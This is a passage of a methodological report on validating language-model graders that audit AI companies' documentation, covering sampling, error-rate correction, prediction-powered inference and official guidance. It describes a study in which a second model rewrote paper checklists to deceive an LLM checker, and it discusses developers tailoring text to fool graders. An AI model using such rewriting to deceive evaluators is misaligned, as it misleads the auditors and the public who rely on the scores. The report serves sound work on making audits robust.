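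Developers who know how an auditor scores them can write for the score. In 2025, Wan and colleagues for the first time gave companies an example of a satisfactory disclosure for each indicator. The companies' entries became longer and more uniform, and more directly addressed the exact elements that earn a point. Almost every IBM entry copied the examples' format, and IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history.

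A published rubric is meant to encourage much of this. IBM disclosed information on six indicators where no other company did, and listed its safety results by category instead of referring readers to another document. But a familiar format could also mislead a grader. The prompt for the Index's agent contained the same example disclosures, so an entry that imitated one would have looked like a good answer whatever its content. This didn't affect the Index because people scored the entries, but many audit prompts also contain worked examples.

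Companies also learned to address a subject without disclosing anything. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with only a sentence explaining that the information is proprietary, where companies had often left a blank before. Google acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 30 indicators, and Amazon did the same on 33. A keyword search would find many of these sentences, and a lenient grader might mark the subject "mentioned" instead of "absent".

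Companies will also keep giving vague answers if a rubric rewards them. Earlier editions of the Index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". For 2025, the team wrote 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. The average score fell from 58 to about 41. Stricter indicators, a different set of companies and real cuts in disclosure could all have contributed, so the fall doesn't measure how far companies had been tailoring their answers to the old rubric. Replacing criteria makes prepared answers less useful, but it also makes scores harder to compare between years.

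*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) showed that a language-model grader can be deceived by rewriting what it grades. The model checked the checklists that authors submit with papers to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Authors must justify each answer, for example on whether others can reproduce the results. The researchers had a second model rewrite the justifications repeatedly to deceive the checker, without changing the papers. The checker then accepted justifications that the papers didn't support. The model tested is now old, but companies may become able to do the same. Mamirov and colleagues offer developers a live dashboard with a score for every item, which would show them which rewrites raise their scores.

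Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers may aim for a high score instead of transparency, and propose three safeguards. Their rubric rewards specific details over general statements, which should help, although a grader can't tell whether the details are true. They expect a vote of three models to be harder to fool, but a phrase that fools one model may fool the others. They also expect comparison with other companies and earlier years to expose inflated scores, but this would fail if every company learned the same phrases.

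Companies already adapt their financial filings to automated readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses automatic downloads of a company's filings to gauge how many machine readers the company expects. In 2011, two researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial text, and investors' software came to rely on it. Companies with more machine readers then used fewer of those words, relative to words that only dictionaries for human readers treat as negative. A company can do this without changing the facts it reports.

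Automated reading can improve documents too. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting*, Cao found fewer of the misreporting patterns that machines can detect as machine readership grew. Similarly, a grader that reliably notices when a document omits the number of test items may lead developers to publish it. The benefit is likely greatest for criteria that require a specific fact, because the easiest way to pass is to supply it.

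Developers can now also use a language model to write the documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a panel of models to grade such a system, and lists the panel as a threat to the study's validity even though people checked some of its grading. If the writer and the grader are related models, the text may unintentionally fit the grader's biases.

An auditor who publishes a rubric should therefore expect the grader's error rates to change. Developers will fill in obvious omissions first, some with facts and some with polished sentences that don't meet the criterion. The remaining failures will be mostly vague statements, so the grader's specificity will probably fall, as with the polished but evasive cards described earlier. Testing the grader against expert labels on documents written before the rubric came out wouldn't reveal the drop.

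## How to validate a grader on a sample

A grader's error rates depend on the company, the type of document and the wording of the criteria, and they can change once developers know the rubric. To learn how often a grader is wrong in a particular audit, the auditor needs experts to label some of that audit's own documents, the validation sample. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the grader, the rubric and the documents.
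2. Sort the documents by type, and draw whole documents at random within each type.
3. Have two experts label every criterion independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Have the experts settle their disagreements, still without seeing the verdicts.
5. Compare the grader's verdicts with the settled labels, and report the errors for each criterion and document type.

### Drawing and labelling the documents

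Freezing the grader means recording its model version, prompt, settings and search software, and saving a copy of every document. Before freezing the grader, the auditor should finish adjusting the prompt on other documents, because a prompt tuned on the validation sample will fit that sample unusually well and make the error rate look too low. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call a similar mistake "double-dipping" in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. Using house-price data, they showed that reusing a prediction model's training data to measure its errors gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

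The auditor can run a new model version on the same labelled documents without asking the experts for more work, but a new type of document or a reworded criterion requires new labels.

The experts should read whole documents, so that their labels also reveal anything the search software missed.

Drawing documents at random prevents the auditor from favouring short files or the ones a company recommends. Drawing within each type ensures that rare types appear in the sample, but the auditor then has to weight the results by each type's share of the documents. Suppose an audit covers 240 system cards and 60 technical files under the same rubric, and the experts label 30 of each. If the grader is wrong on 10% of verdicts for the cards and 30% for the files, the simple average is 20%, but the error rate for the whole audit is 14% because four-fifths of the documents are cards.

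*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values AI agents display, validated its grader similarly. Three psychologists independently scored 100 records of agents at work, using a fixed rubric and without seeing the grader's scores. The grader matched them exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Its most common error was a lenient one, giving full marks where the psychologists gave half.

Errors often cluster in a few criteria. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a judge that made 85 errors across 130 checklist lines, with 25 of them on five lines. The judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of present ones. An auditor who knew only the total number of errors wouldn't know which lines to recheck, or that nearly all the risk was in the "met" verdicts.

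### What 59 error-free verdicts prove

Suppose a grader is wrong 5% of the time. The probability that it gets 59 independent verdicts right in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and a less accurate grader would do so less often. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 independent verdicts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Checking 58 verdicts is not quite enough, because the probability is then 5.1%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 verdicts without an error. If the auditor finds one error, the 5% claim requires 93 verdicts instead of 59.

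The 59 verdicts must be of the kind the claim is about. To show that the grader passes fewer than 5% of real omissions, the auditor needs 59 criteria that the experts marked "not met". If the documents meet 75% of the criteria, finding those 59 takes about 236 labels.

The evidence for a single criterion is usually much weaker. If 8 of 30 documents fail a criterion and the grader catches all 8, its true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 31%. A report should therefore give the counts ("8 of 8"), not just a specificity of 100%.

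The standard margin of error is zero when the sample contains no errors, so it is useless here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such intervals are unreliable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Why verdicts from one document count for less

All these calculations assume independent verdicts, but verdicts on the same document tend to be right or wrong together. If the search software fails to open an appendix, the grader will miss everything in it. If a company writes vaguely, the grader may be too generous on many criteria at once. Grading several criteria in one prompt also links their verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a verdict on one criterion can depend on which others the judge is assessing at the same time.

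The formula for a panel's effective votes works here too, with m as the number of verdicts per document and r as the correlation between errors in the same document. Dividing the total number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1) × r shows how many independent verdicts a sample of 400 is worth:

| Sample | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 documents, 40 criteria each | 400 | 82 | 10 |
| 40 documents, 10 criteria each | 400 | 211 | 40 |

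If a sample contains 60 error-free verdicts, 20 from each of three documents, it doesn't support an error rate below 5%. Even a small correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same document makes the sample worth only about 21 independent verdicts, which supports an error rate below about 13%. The auditor can't estimate this correlation from a sample without errors, and has to take it from a pilot or earlier audits.

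*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow as scores within each group become more correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which studies benchmarks with problems from as few as two sources, notes that these errors come out too small when there are few groups. In an audit, the groups may be companies. Forty system cards from three developers reveal little about how the grader would handle a fourth developer's cards, so it is better to label a few documents from each of many companies.

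### Correcting a score for known error rates

Once the auditor has measured sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the observed rate can run backwards. The observed rate equals 1 − specificity plus Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true rate. Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

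With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, an observed rate of 35% is corrected to (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 20%. An observed rate of 15% would be corrected to −7%. A true rate can't be negative, so either chance has distorted the figures or the error rates no longer apply.

Suppose the auditor moves to a new type of document, on which the grader's specificity falls to 0.65. If these documents also meet 20% of the criteria, the grader will mark 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 47% as met. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.47 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 36%. The corrected figure is closer to the truth than the raw one, but it is still 16 points too high, and it may be more misleading because readers will assume the correction has removed the bias. With the new specificity, which the auditor can only measure using new expert labels, the formula gives the right answer of (0.47 − 0.35)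 / 0.60 = 20%.

The corrected score also needs a margin of error that covers both the audit and the validation sample. Lee and colleagues give this formula for its variance, where n is the number of verdicts in the audit, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled criteria that are met and not met:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

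If 35% of a grader's 2,000 verdicts are "met", and the 200 labels are split evenly between met and not met, the corrected rate is 20%, give or take 9 points. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so more labels for failed criteria would help most. Lee and colleagues derive the best split, which here is about 42 met and 158 not met. This split reduces the margin to about 7.4 points. A random sample from documents that meet 20% of the criteria has almost exactly this mix. Well-written documents fail few criteria, so an audit of them may need many more labels.

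With margins this wide, the grader may not help at all. If the auditor just averaged 200 randomly drawn expert labels, the estimate would be 20% with a margin of only 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on pairs of chatbot answers met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of answers, even the small model GPT-4.1 mini met it.

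An auditor who only wants the average for a whole industry might therefore do better without a grader. The grader is still useful for finding the criteria each document fails, which a sample can't show.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method combines the two sources of evidence more directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the grader's average on the unlabelled documents and subtract its average error on the labelled ones:

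estimate = average grader score (unlabelled) − average of (grader score − expert score) (labelled)

Suppose the grader gives 270 unlabelled files an average score of 47%. On 30 other files, drawn at random and labelled by experts, the grader's average is 48% and the experts' is 21%. The corrected estimate is 47 − (48 − 21) = 20%. The auditor doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity, or to assume that either is the same as in an earlier audit.

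The 95% margin of error depends on how much the grader's errors vary between documents:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / labelled documents + variance of grader scores / unlabelled documents)

If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points and the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 15, the margin is 4.0 points. If the experts' scores also have a standard deviation of 15, the 30 labelled files alone would give a margin of 5.4 points, and the auditor would need 54 labelled files to match 4.0. The method subtracts any constant error, so a grader that scores every file 27 points too high does no harm, but one that scores some files 50 points too high and others accurately makes the estimate less precise. Because this version uses one score per document, errors that cluster within a document don't make the margin too small.

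Prediction-powered inference can still be worse than using the labels alone if the grader's errors vary a lot. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) fixed this by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get. With a weight of zero, the method uses only the labels. The table compares the methods for the earlier example of 200 random labels and 2,000 other verdicts, treating all verdicts as independent.

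| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Correction formula | 20% | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 20% | ±4.4 points |

PPI++ gives the grader just under half weight here. Its margin is the narrowest, but only about one point narrower than with the labels alone.

The method requires the labelled and unlabelled documents to come from the same population. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested, including using the labels alone, was biased if the labelled documents differed systematically from the unlabelled ones in ways that the data didn't capture. This would happen if the experts skipped the files they found hardest to judge.

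An auditor using prediction-powered inference can't reuse labels from an audit where documents met a different share of the criteria. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 inflates the score by 15 points when documents meet 20% of the criteria, but by only 5 points when they meet 60%. Subtracting the first error from the second group's score of 65% gives 50%, which is 10 points too low, whereas the correction formula gives the correct 60%. If only the share of criteria met has changed, the auditor can reuse old labels with the correction formula. If the grader's error rates may have changed too, the auditor needs new labels, and prediction-powered inference or PPI++ will usually make better use of them.

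### When errors differ between the companies compared

Unequal errors can create a false gap between two companies, as they did for Companies A and B earlier. More generally, a company's bias is:

bias = false-acceptance rate × (1 − true rate) − false-rejection rate × true rate

The error in the measured gap between two companies is the difference between the grader's biases on them. Even if the grader has the same error rates on both companies, its biases will differ unless the companies' true rates are also equal.

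Fiedler compared several corrections on the biology questions where two judges were much worse at grading one model than the other. The model Gemma 3 12B had in fact answered 4.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
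| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error larger because it divides any mismatch by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was small. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and it still exaggerated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals for each system compared, and weakening the conclusion if either measure is low or differs between systems. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the error rates for the two models were statistically compatible, yet the shared correction produced a confident estimate of a difference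 where there was almost none.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), six language models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six styles of prompting. An automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer looked excellent overall, with an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 replies. But among replies that made no unsupported claim, it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 (2.6%) under one style and 7 of 21 (33.3%) under another. The variation across all six styles was not statistically significant, so some of it may be chance.

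The more convincing test used the same 300 pairs of question and model under different prompts. According to the scorer, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher when the prompt expressed certainty that the model knew the answer than when the prompt was neutral. According to the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. In two other comparisons, the scorer and the reference labels agreed on the direction of the change. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the scorer's disagreement with them depended on the prompt, but it doesn't show which was right.

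Crayton also tried the correction formula, with separate error rates estimated from 48 replies per style. The formula reduced one difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but its interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the compared replies directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. An auditor who wants to say that one company is more transparent than another should therefore have experts label documents from both companies on the same criteria. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 negative items per group.

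### Searching for failures and stopping early

Most of the labels in a random sample can fall on criteria that the grader handles well. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed a method that lets an auditor look for weak spots and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They tested it on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with people on 88% of 2,268 judgments, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With 81 notes per category, 58% is too low to be explained by chance.

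Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when an auditor tests the weakest-looking categories first and checks for significance after every label. Anyone who keeps checking will eventually find a "significant" failure, even in a system that has none. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system is good enough in every sizeable category.

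Suppose the claim is that accuracy is at least 83% everywhere, the threshold in the clinical experiment. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that accuracy in some category is really 60%. Each new label multiplies the money by how much better 60% predicts the result than 83% does:

- If the system is right, the money shrinks by a factor of 0.60 / 0.83 = 0.72.
- If the system is wrong, it grows by a factor of 0.40 / 0.17 = 2.35.

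If accuracy is exactly 83%, the auditor breaks even on average, and if it is higher, the auditor loses money on average. No choice of categories or stopping time can change this, so if the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches 20 dollars can stop and reject the claim at the usual 5% level. Six errors in the first 12 labels would be enough, since they would bring the total to 24 dollars. In a category with 58% accuracy, reaching 20 dollars would typically take about 18 labels.

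The most effective version in the study also learned which categories to check and how large a failure to bet on. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak category needed 15 to 25 labels. For a document audit, the categories would be criteria or document types. Zhou and colleagues counted only groups that made up at least 5% of cases, so an auditor with 40 criteria would have to lower that limit to detect a failure on just one of them.

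An auditor needs longer to pass a grader than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues run a second test for passing, which begins only after the auditor has used a set number of labels to search for a failure. Even then, a pass means only that this search found no problem. In their simulations, auditors who sampled by a fixed plan often passed systems that had a serious weakness.

Labels from a search for the worst-looking cases can't measure a grader's average accuracy. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample that deliberately included many difficult replies, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. An auditor can use a quick search to reject a bad grader, then draw a separate random sample to estimate the error rates of any grader that passes.

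### Whether the reference labels are right

Every method so far treats the experts' labels as correct. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. Three trained people and five language models labeled 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI assistant, using a list of 72 codes for topics such as grading or lesson planning. On average, two people's sets of codes overlapped by 52%, while a model's and a person's overlapped by 30%, so the models were clearly worse by the usual standard.

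An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher expressed a preference in 515 comparisons between a person's set and a model's, and chose the person's set in 51.5% of them. Chance could easily produce a split this close to even.

The near tie is an average over very different models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 59% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37% of the time. Results also varied by code. When people and models disagreed about a code for English language skills, the expert endorsed it in 61% of cases where only a model had applied it and 30% of cases where only a person had. For a code on adapting support to students' levels, the figures were 27% for models and 86% for people. The human coders had agreed with each other fairly well on the English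 language code, so they may have shared too narrow a reading of it.

A different expert might have sided with the human coders, and half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. The study therefore shows that a grader's agreement with trained people can be a misleading measure of its quality, but not how often. Audit criteria such as "states the number of test items" also leave less room for interpretation than many of these codes. The problem is probably worst for criteria that require judging whether an explanation is adequate.

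An auditor can adapt the method by sending cases where the grader and the settled labels disagree to a third expert, who sees the document and both answers but not which answer came from the grader. This review can reveal errors in the labels. But if it covers only disagreements, as in Zhu's re-examination of the safety frameworks, it can hardly make the grader look worse. The auditor should therefore add some cases where the grader and the labels agreed, have the third expert answer those before seeing any verdict, and report the error rates before and after the review.

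Another language model shouldn't replace the third expert. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, graders often made the same mistakes, and 12 of the confident errors were on health answers that physicians had labelled unanimously. A model brought in to settle those cases might well have sided with the grader.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It uses at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the others. The model gets some leeway because it costs less, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

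That test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical when documents are long. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the disagreement grows. By default, the model passes if the increase is reliably below 10%. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough, but 100 criteria from three documents would not be, for the reasons above.

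Both tests need at least three labels per item, so an auditor with two experts would have to add a third for part of the sample. Each test also gives a single verdict on the whole set of items, which could hide a criterion on which the grader nearly always fails. Both tests measure the grader against what the experts agree on, so they can't detect an error that the experts share. A grader that noticed omissions all three experts had overlooked would lower the panel's agreement and might fail the tests.

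## What official guidance and reporting standards ask of auditors

An auditor who follows the five validation steps above goes beyond the most relevant official guidance. Governments have begun to publish advice on language-model graders, but it is voluntary and covers tests of what AI models can do. Nobody seems to have published rules for using a grader to audit documents, so auditors have to borrow them from related fields.

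### The Network's guidance

The closest official source is *Best Practice* on automated evaluation, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced the document in July 2026 as the Network's first guidance of this kind. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on AI models, often with a second model marking the answers.

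Its main rule on graders is that evaluators should check their scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network also advises evaluators to:

- decide explicitly whether to automate the marking, because automation favours whatever a machine can easily score;
- check the grader for bias and calibration;
- consider using several graders or prediction-powered inference;
- keep full logs of the grader's work as well as the tested model's, along with model versions, prompts and settings.

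The guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out how to interpret results. Under it, evaluators may use a language model to scan test transcripts for signs of cheating, and they should check a representative sample of its findings against human labels. This scanning is close to a document audit, because in both tasks the model reads a long text and decides whether it contains a particular thing.

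The rule is easy to satisfy with weak evidence, because the Network sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement. An auditor could compare 20 verdicts with one colleague's labels, find 70% agreement and still have followed the rule. The grader that always answers "met" could also pass such a check.

A second rule is to keep the data used to adjust a test separate from the data used for the final result. The Network suggests using a few items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This advice is about getting the best performance out of the tested model, but it extends to other aspects of the test protocol. The Network's definition of the protocol includes how outputs are scored, so the advice arguably applies to a grader's prompt too.

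The suggested proportions would work poorly for an audit. Suppose experts label 80 system cards, 20 of which fail one criterion, and the grader correctly flags every failure among the cards held back for the final check.

| Cards held back | Failures among them | Share of failures the grader could still be missing (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (25%) | 5 | up to 45% |
| 40 (50%) | 10 | up to 26% |
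| 60 (75%) | 15 | up to 18% |

An auditor should therefore hold back most of the labelled documents. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more.

Comparisons between models also require the same rubric and grader throughout. That is difficult for an auditor who scores companies every year, because developers retire old models. Even a model that keeps its name can change. The Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different capabilities, and that answers can vary even when the randomness setting is zero. This warning is about the models being tested, but auditors often reach their graders through the same commercial services. A simple precaution is to rerun the grader on a few labelled documents before each new batch.

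### Drafts and codes

The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and refers readers to it for more detail on scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The document was probably still a draft in early December, when NIST's centre listed no final version among its updates, though the list may be incomplete. Its practices are voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who test AI systems.

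Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports several of the draft's practices, including recording a test's settings, releasing transcripts and qualifying claims. It also describes how grading errors can distort measures other than the average score. In a test of customer-service agents, a faulty answer key marked some correct solutions as wrong, which made agents that had been confident in those solutions look overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved.

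A document audit could go wrong in the same way. If an auditor used a grader to check companies' system cards for the disclosures they had promised, every disclosure the grader missed would look like a broken promise.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (an association of organisations that test AI), sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These conditions affect how freely an auditor can work, but meeting them does not show that a grader's verdicts are right.

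The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI carries more legal weight, because developers who sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the Network notes, the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly demonstrate internal validity with an unchecked grader. But the requirement applies only to tests of models, not to an auditor's use of a grader to read the developer's files.

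### Three sets of cards

Researchers have proposed more detailed standards for reporting on graders. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues set out 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final grader and its evaluation. Several of the questions address weaknesses that appeared in earlier audits:

- whether anyone has validated the criteria in the present context;
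- whether the test set includes difficult cases as well as a random sample;
- whether the criteria changed after the trial phase;
- what harm incorrect results could cause.

A team could truthfully write that it had never validated its grader and still complete the card. Chehbouni and colleagues let the user decide what counts as good enough, because that depends on the task. They developed the cards around summarising texts, labelling data and judging chatbot safety, and caution that the questions may not fully apply to other uses.

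Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gather published test results into a common record. The record can include the grader's configuration, but only if somebody has published it. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

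For ordinary benchmarks, the reproducibility check covers only two settings, the tested model's randomness and its maximum output length, so even reporting both would reveal nothing about the grader. Reuel and colleagues also include a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained or has been superseded, which would help readers spot an outdated validation, but it was empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks, so the only penalty for leaving fields blank is that readers can see the gaps.

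Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, go furthest in linking a grader's results to a decision. Their framework is for AI systems that draft texts in fields such as law. A team issues a new card each time it revises the system. The card records the grader's average score and the experts' average score on every part of the rubric, the gap between them, and whether the system is ready for use. Komarla and Szymanski say teams should set a minimum score for each part, so that a good average can't hide a bad result on one of them.

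The example they give shows why this matters. A system from the nonprofit Redo.io drafts statistical evidence for defendants who allege racial disparities in California's courts. A GPT model graded each of 30 reports 15 times, and three experts scored the same reports. The overall averages were close, at 0.92 for the grader and 0.88 for the experts, but some of the parts were not:

| Part of the rubric | Grader | Experts |
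|---|---|---|
| Puts odds ratios in the context of sample size | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| States the limits of the data | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Compares the statistical methods | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Puts relative risks in the context of their uncertainty | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Where the gap is small, Komarla and Szymanski would let the grader work alone in later rounds. This is risky because two averages can match while the individual scores differ, as happened with ChatGPT on the medical overviews. The experts' average was also a poor standard here, because their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.08 and two of the three pairs of experts agreed less often than chance would predict. Komarla and Szymanski blamed an unclear rubric and did not approve the system for release. They had set no minimum scores in advance, and acknowledge that the system would have missed a minimum of 0.80 on two parts.

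### A grader from another family

Under MERCI Cards, the grader should come from a different model family than the system it grades, because models tend to favour their own family's output. It should also use at least as much reasoning effort as that system. A team may depart from either rule if it records that it did so.

The rule is hard to follow when a study compares several model families. Komarla and Szymanski compared 11 versions of their system, eight built on Claude models and three on GPT. According to their text, one GPT grader scored all 11, which would break the rule for the three GPT versions. Their table instead lists Claude Opus as the grader for those three, which would satisfy the rule but mean that the two families had different graders. Either way, the comparison between the families is doubtful.

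An auditor who ranks system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has the same problem. A grader from a fourth developer would avoid it, as long as none of the three companies had used that developer's model to draft its card. Otherwise, the auditor can run one grader from each company on every card and check whether each grader favours its own maker's card. But Gorbett and colleagues found that graders from different families still make many of the same errors, so this check can't replace expert labels.

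### When to validate again

None of these documents gives a firm rule for when a change requires new validation. The table compares the relevant parts of each with what the evidence in earlier sections implies.

| What changes | What existing guidance offers | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's model or prompt | The Network: record the version and use one grader for all results compared | A rerun on documents that experts have already labelled |
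| The wording of a criterion | Komarla and Szymanski: compare scores only on unchanged parts of the rubric | New labels for that criterion |
| The type of document, or the companies | Chehbouni and colleagues: ask whether the criteria have been validated in this context | New labels on the new documents |
| Developers' knowledge of the rubric | Chehbouni and colleagues: plan how to maintain or retire an evaluation in changing conditions | New labels on documents written since the rubric came out |

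Komarla and Szymanski's framework assumes that all the inputs are similar enough for one setup to handle. That assumption is reasonable for 30 reports in a single format, but auditors reviewing a mix of system cards and technical files would have to test it.

If an auditor reruns the grader on labelled documents and then adjusts the prompt, those documents have been used for tuning, so the auditor should keep other labelled documents unused to test the grader when the model next changes.

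### What financial auditors must do

Auditors of company accounts have long used automated tools, and their standards are stricter about evidence. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, requires auditors who rely on information from the company to evaluate whether it is reliable enough. Where necessary, they must also obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has a similar rule.

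The PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to address software that analyses electronic data. If an auditor uses one procedure for two purposes, such as finding unusual transactions and testing them, the procedure must achieve the objectives of both. Distinguishing between purposes is useful for graders too. A grader that catches 90% of omissions but raises many false alarms may be good enough to choose which system cards a person should read, but it would not be good enough to produce a published score without a person reading the cards.

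Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. Auditing has detailed standards, but the council's review of the six largest audit firms found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

Three practices from financial auditing transfer well to a document audit. First, the auditor remains responsible for the conclusion, whatever tool produced the evidence. Second, auditors check that a ledger is complete, which corresponds to checking that the search software found every relevant passage. Third, auditors who test a sample of transactions decide in advance what error rate they can tolerate, then choose a sample large enough to test for it. The AI guidance mostly leaves out this third practice.

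The comparison with financial auditing fails because a financial auditor can check a company's claims against other evidence, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance or counting the stock in a warehouse. A document grader has only the company's own account of itself. Relying on that account alone is like checking that an annual report contains all the required notes without looking at the books.

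### Access and the right to publish

Auditors of AI developers mostly depend on the access that developers agree to give them, whereas financial auditors usually have a legal right to see a company's books. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but describes it only in general terms. Evaluators have typically received limited access, information and time.

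In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

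This kind of access could close the gap a grader leaves, because an insider can compare a published figure with the test records, the non-public material that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see. But access is only an opportunity to gather evidence, a distinction Brookings draws in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The agreed scope also matters, because an assessor whose agreement covers a model's behaviour may have no right to see how the company scored its own documentation.

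The evidence an auditor needs to check a grader depends on who ran it. An auditor who runs the grader needs every version of the documents, the records behind them, and the freedom to choose which documents the experts label. If the company ran the grader and presents the scores, the auditor also needs the rubric, the prompt, the model version and the logs of every run, including discarded ones. Otherwise the company could grade its documentation with five prompts and submit only the best result, and the auditor could not detect this from that run's log.

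The auditor should also be able to run the company's grader on documents the auditor chooses, including cards edited to test whether the verdict changes when it should.

Redactions can stop readers from checking a verdict, since they may remove the passage the grader quoted. Error counts, such as 12 of 30 omissions passed by the grader, reveal nothing confidential, so an auditor can insist beforehand that the company may not redact them. Delays also need a limit, because customers and regulators may rely on the company's score in the meantime.

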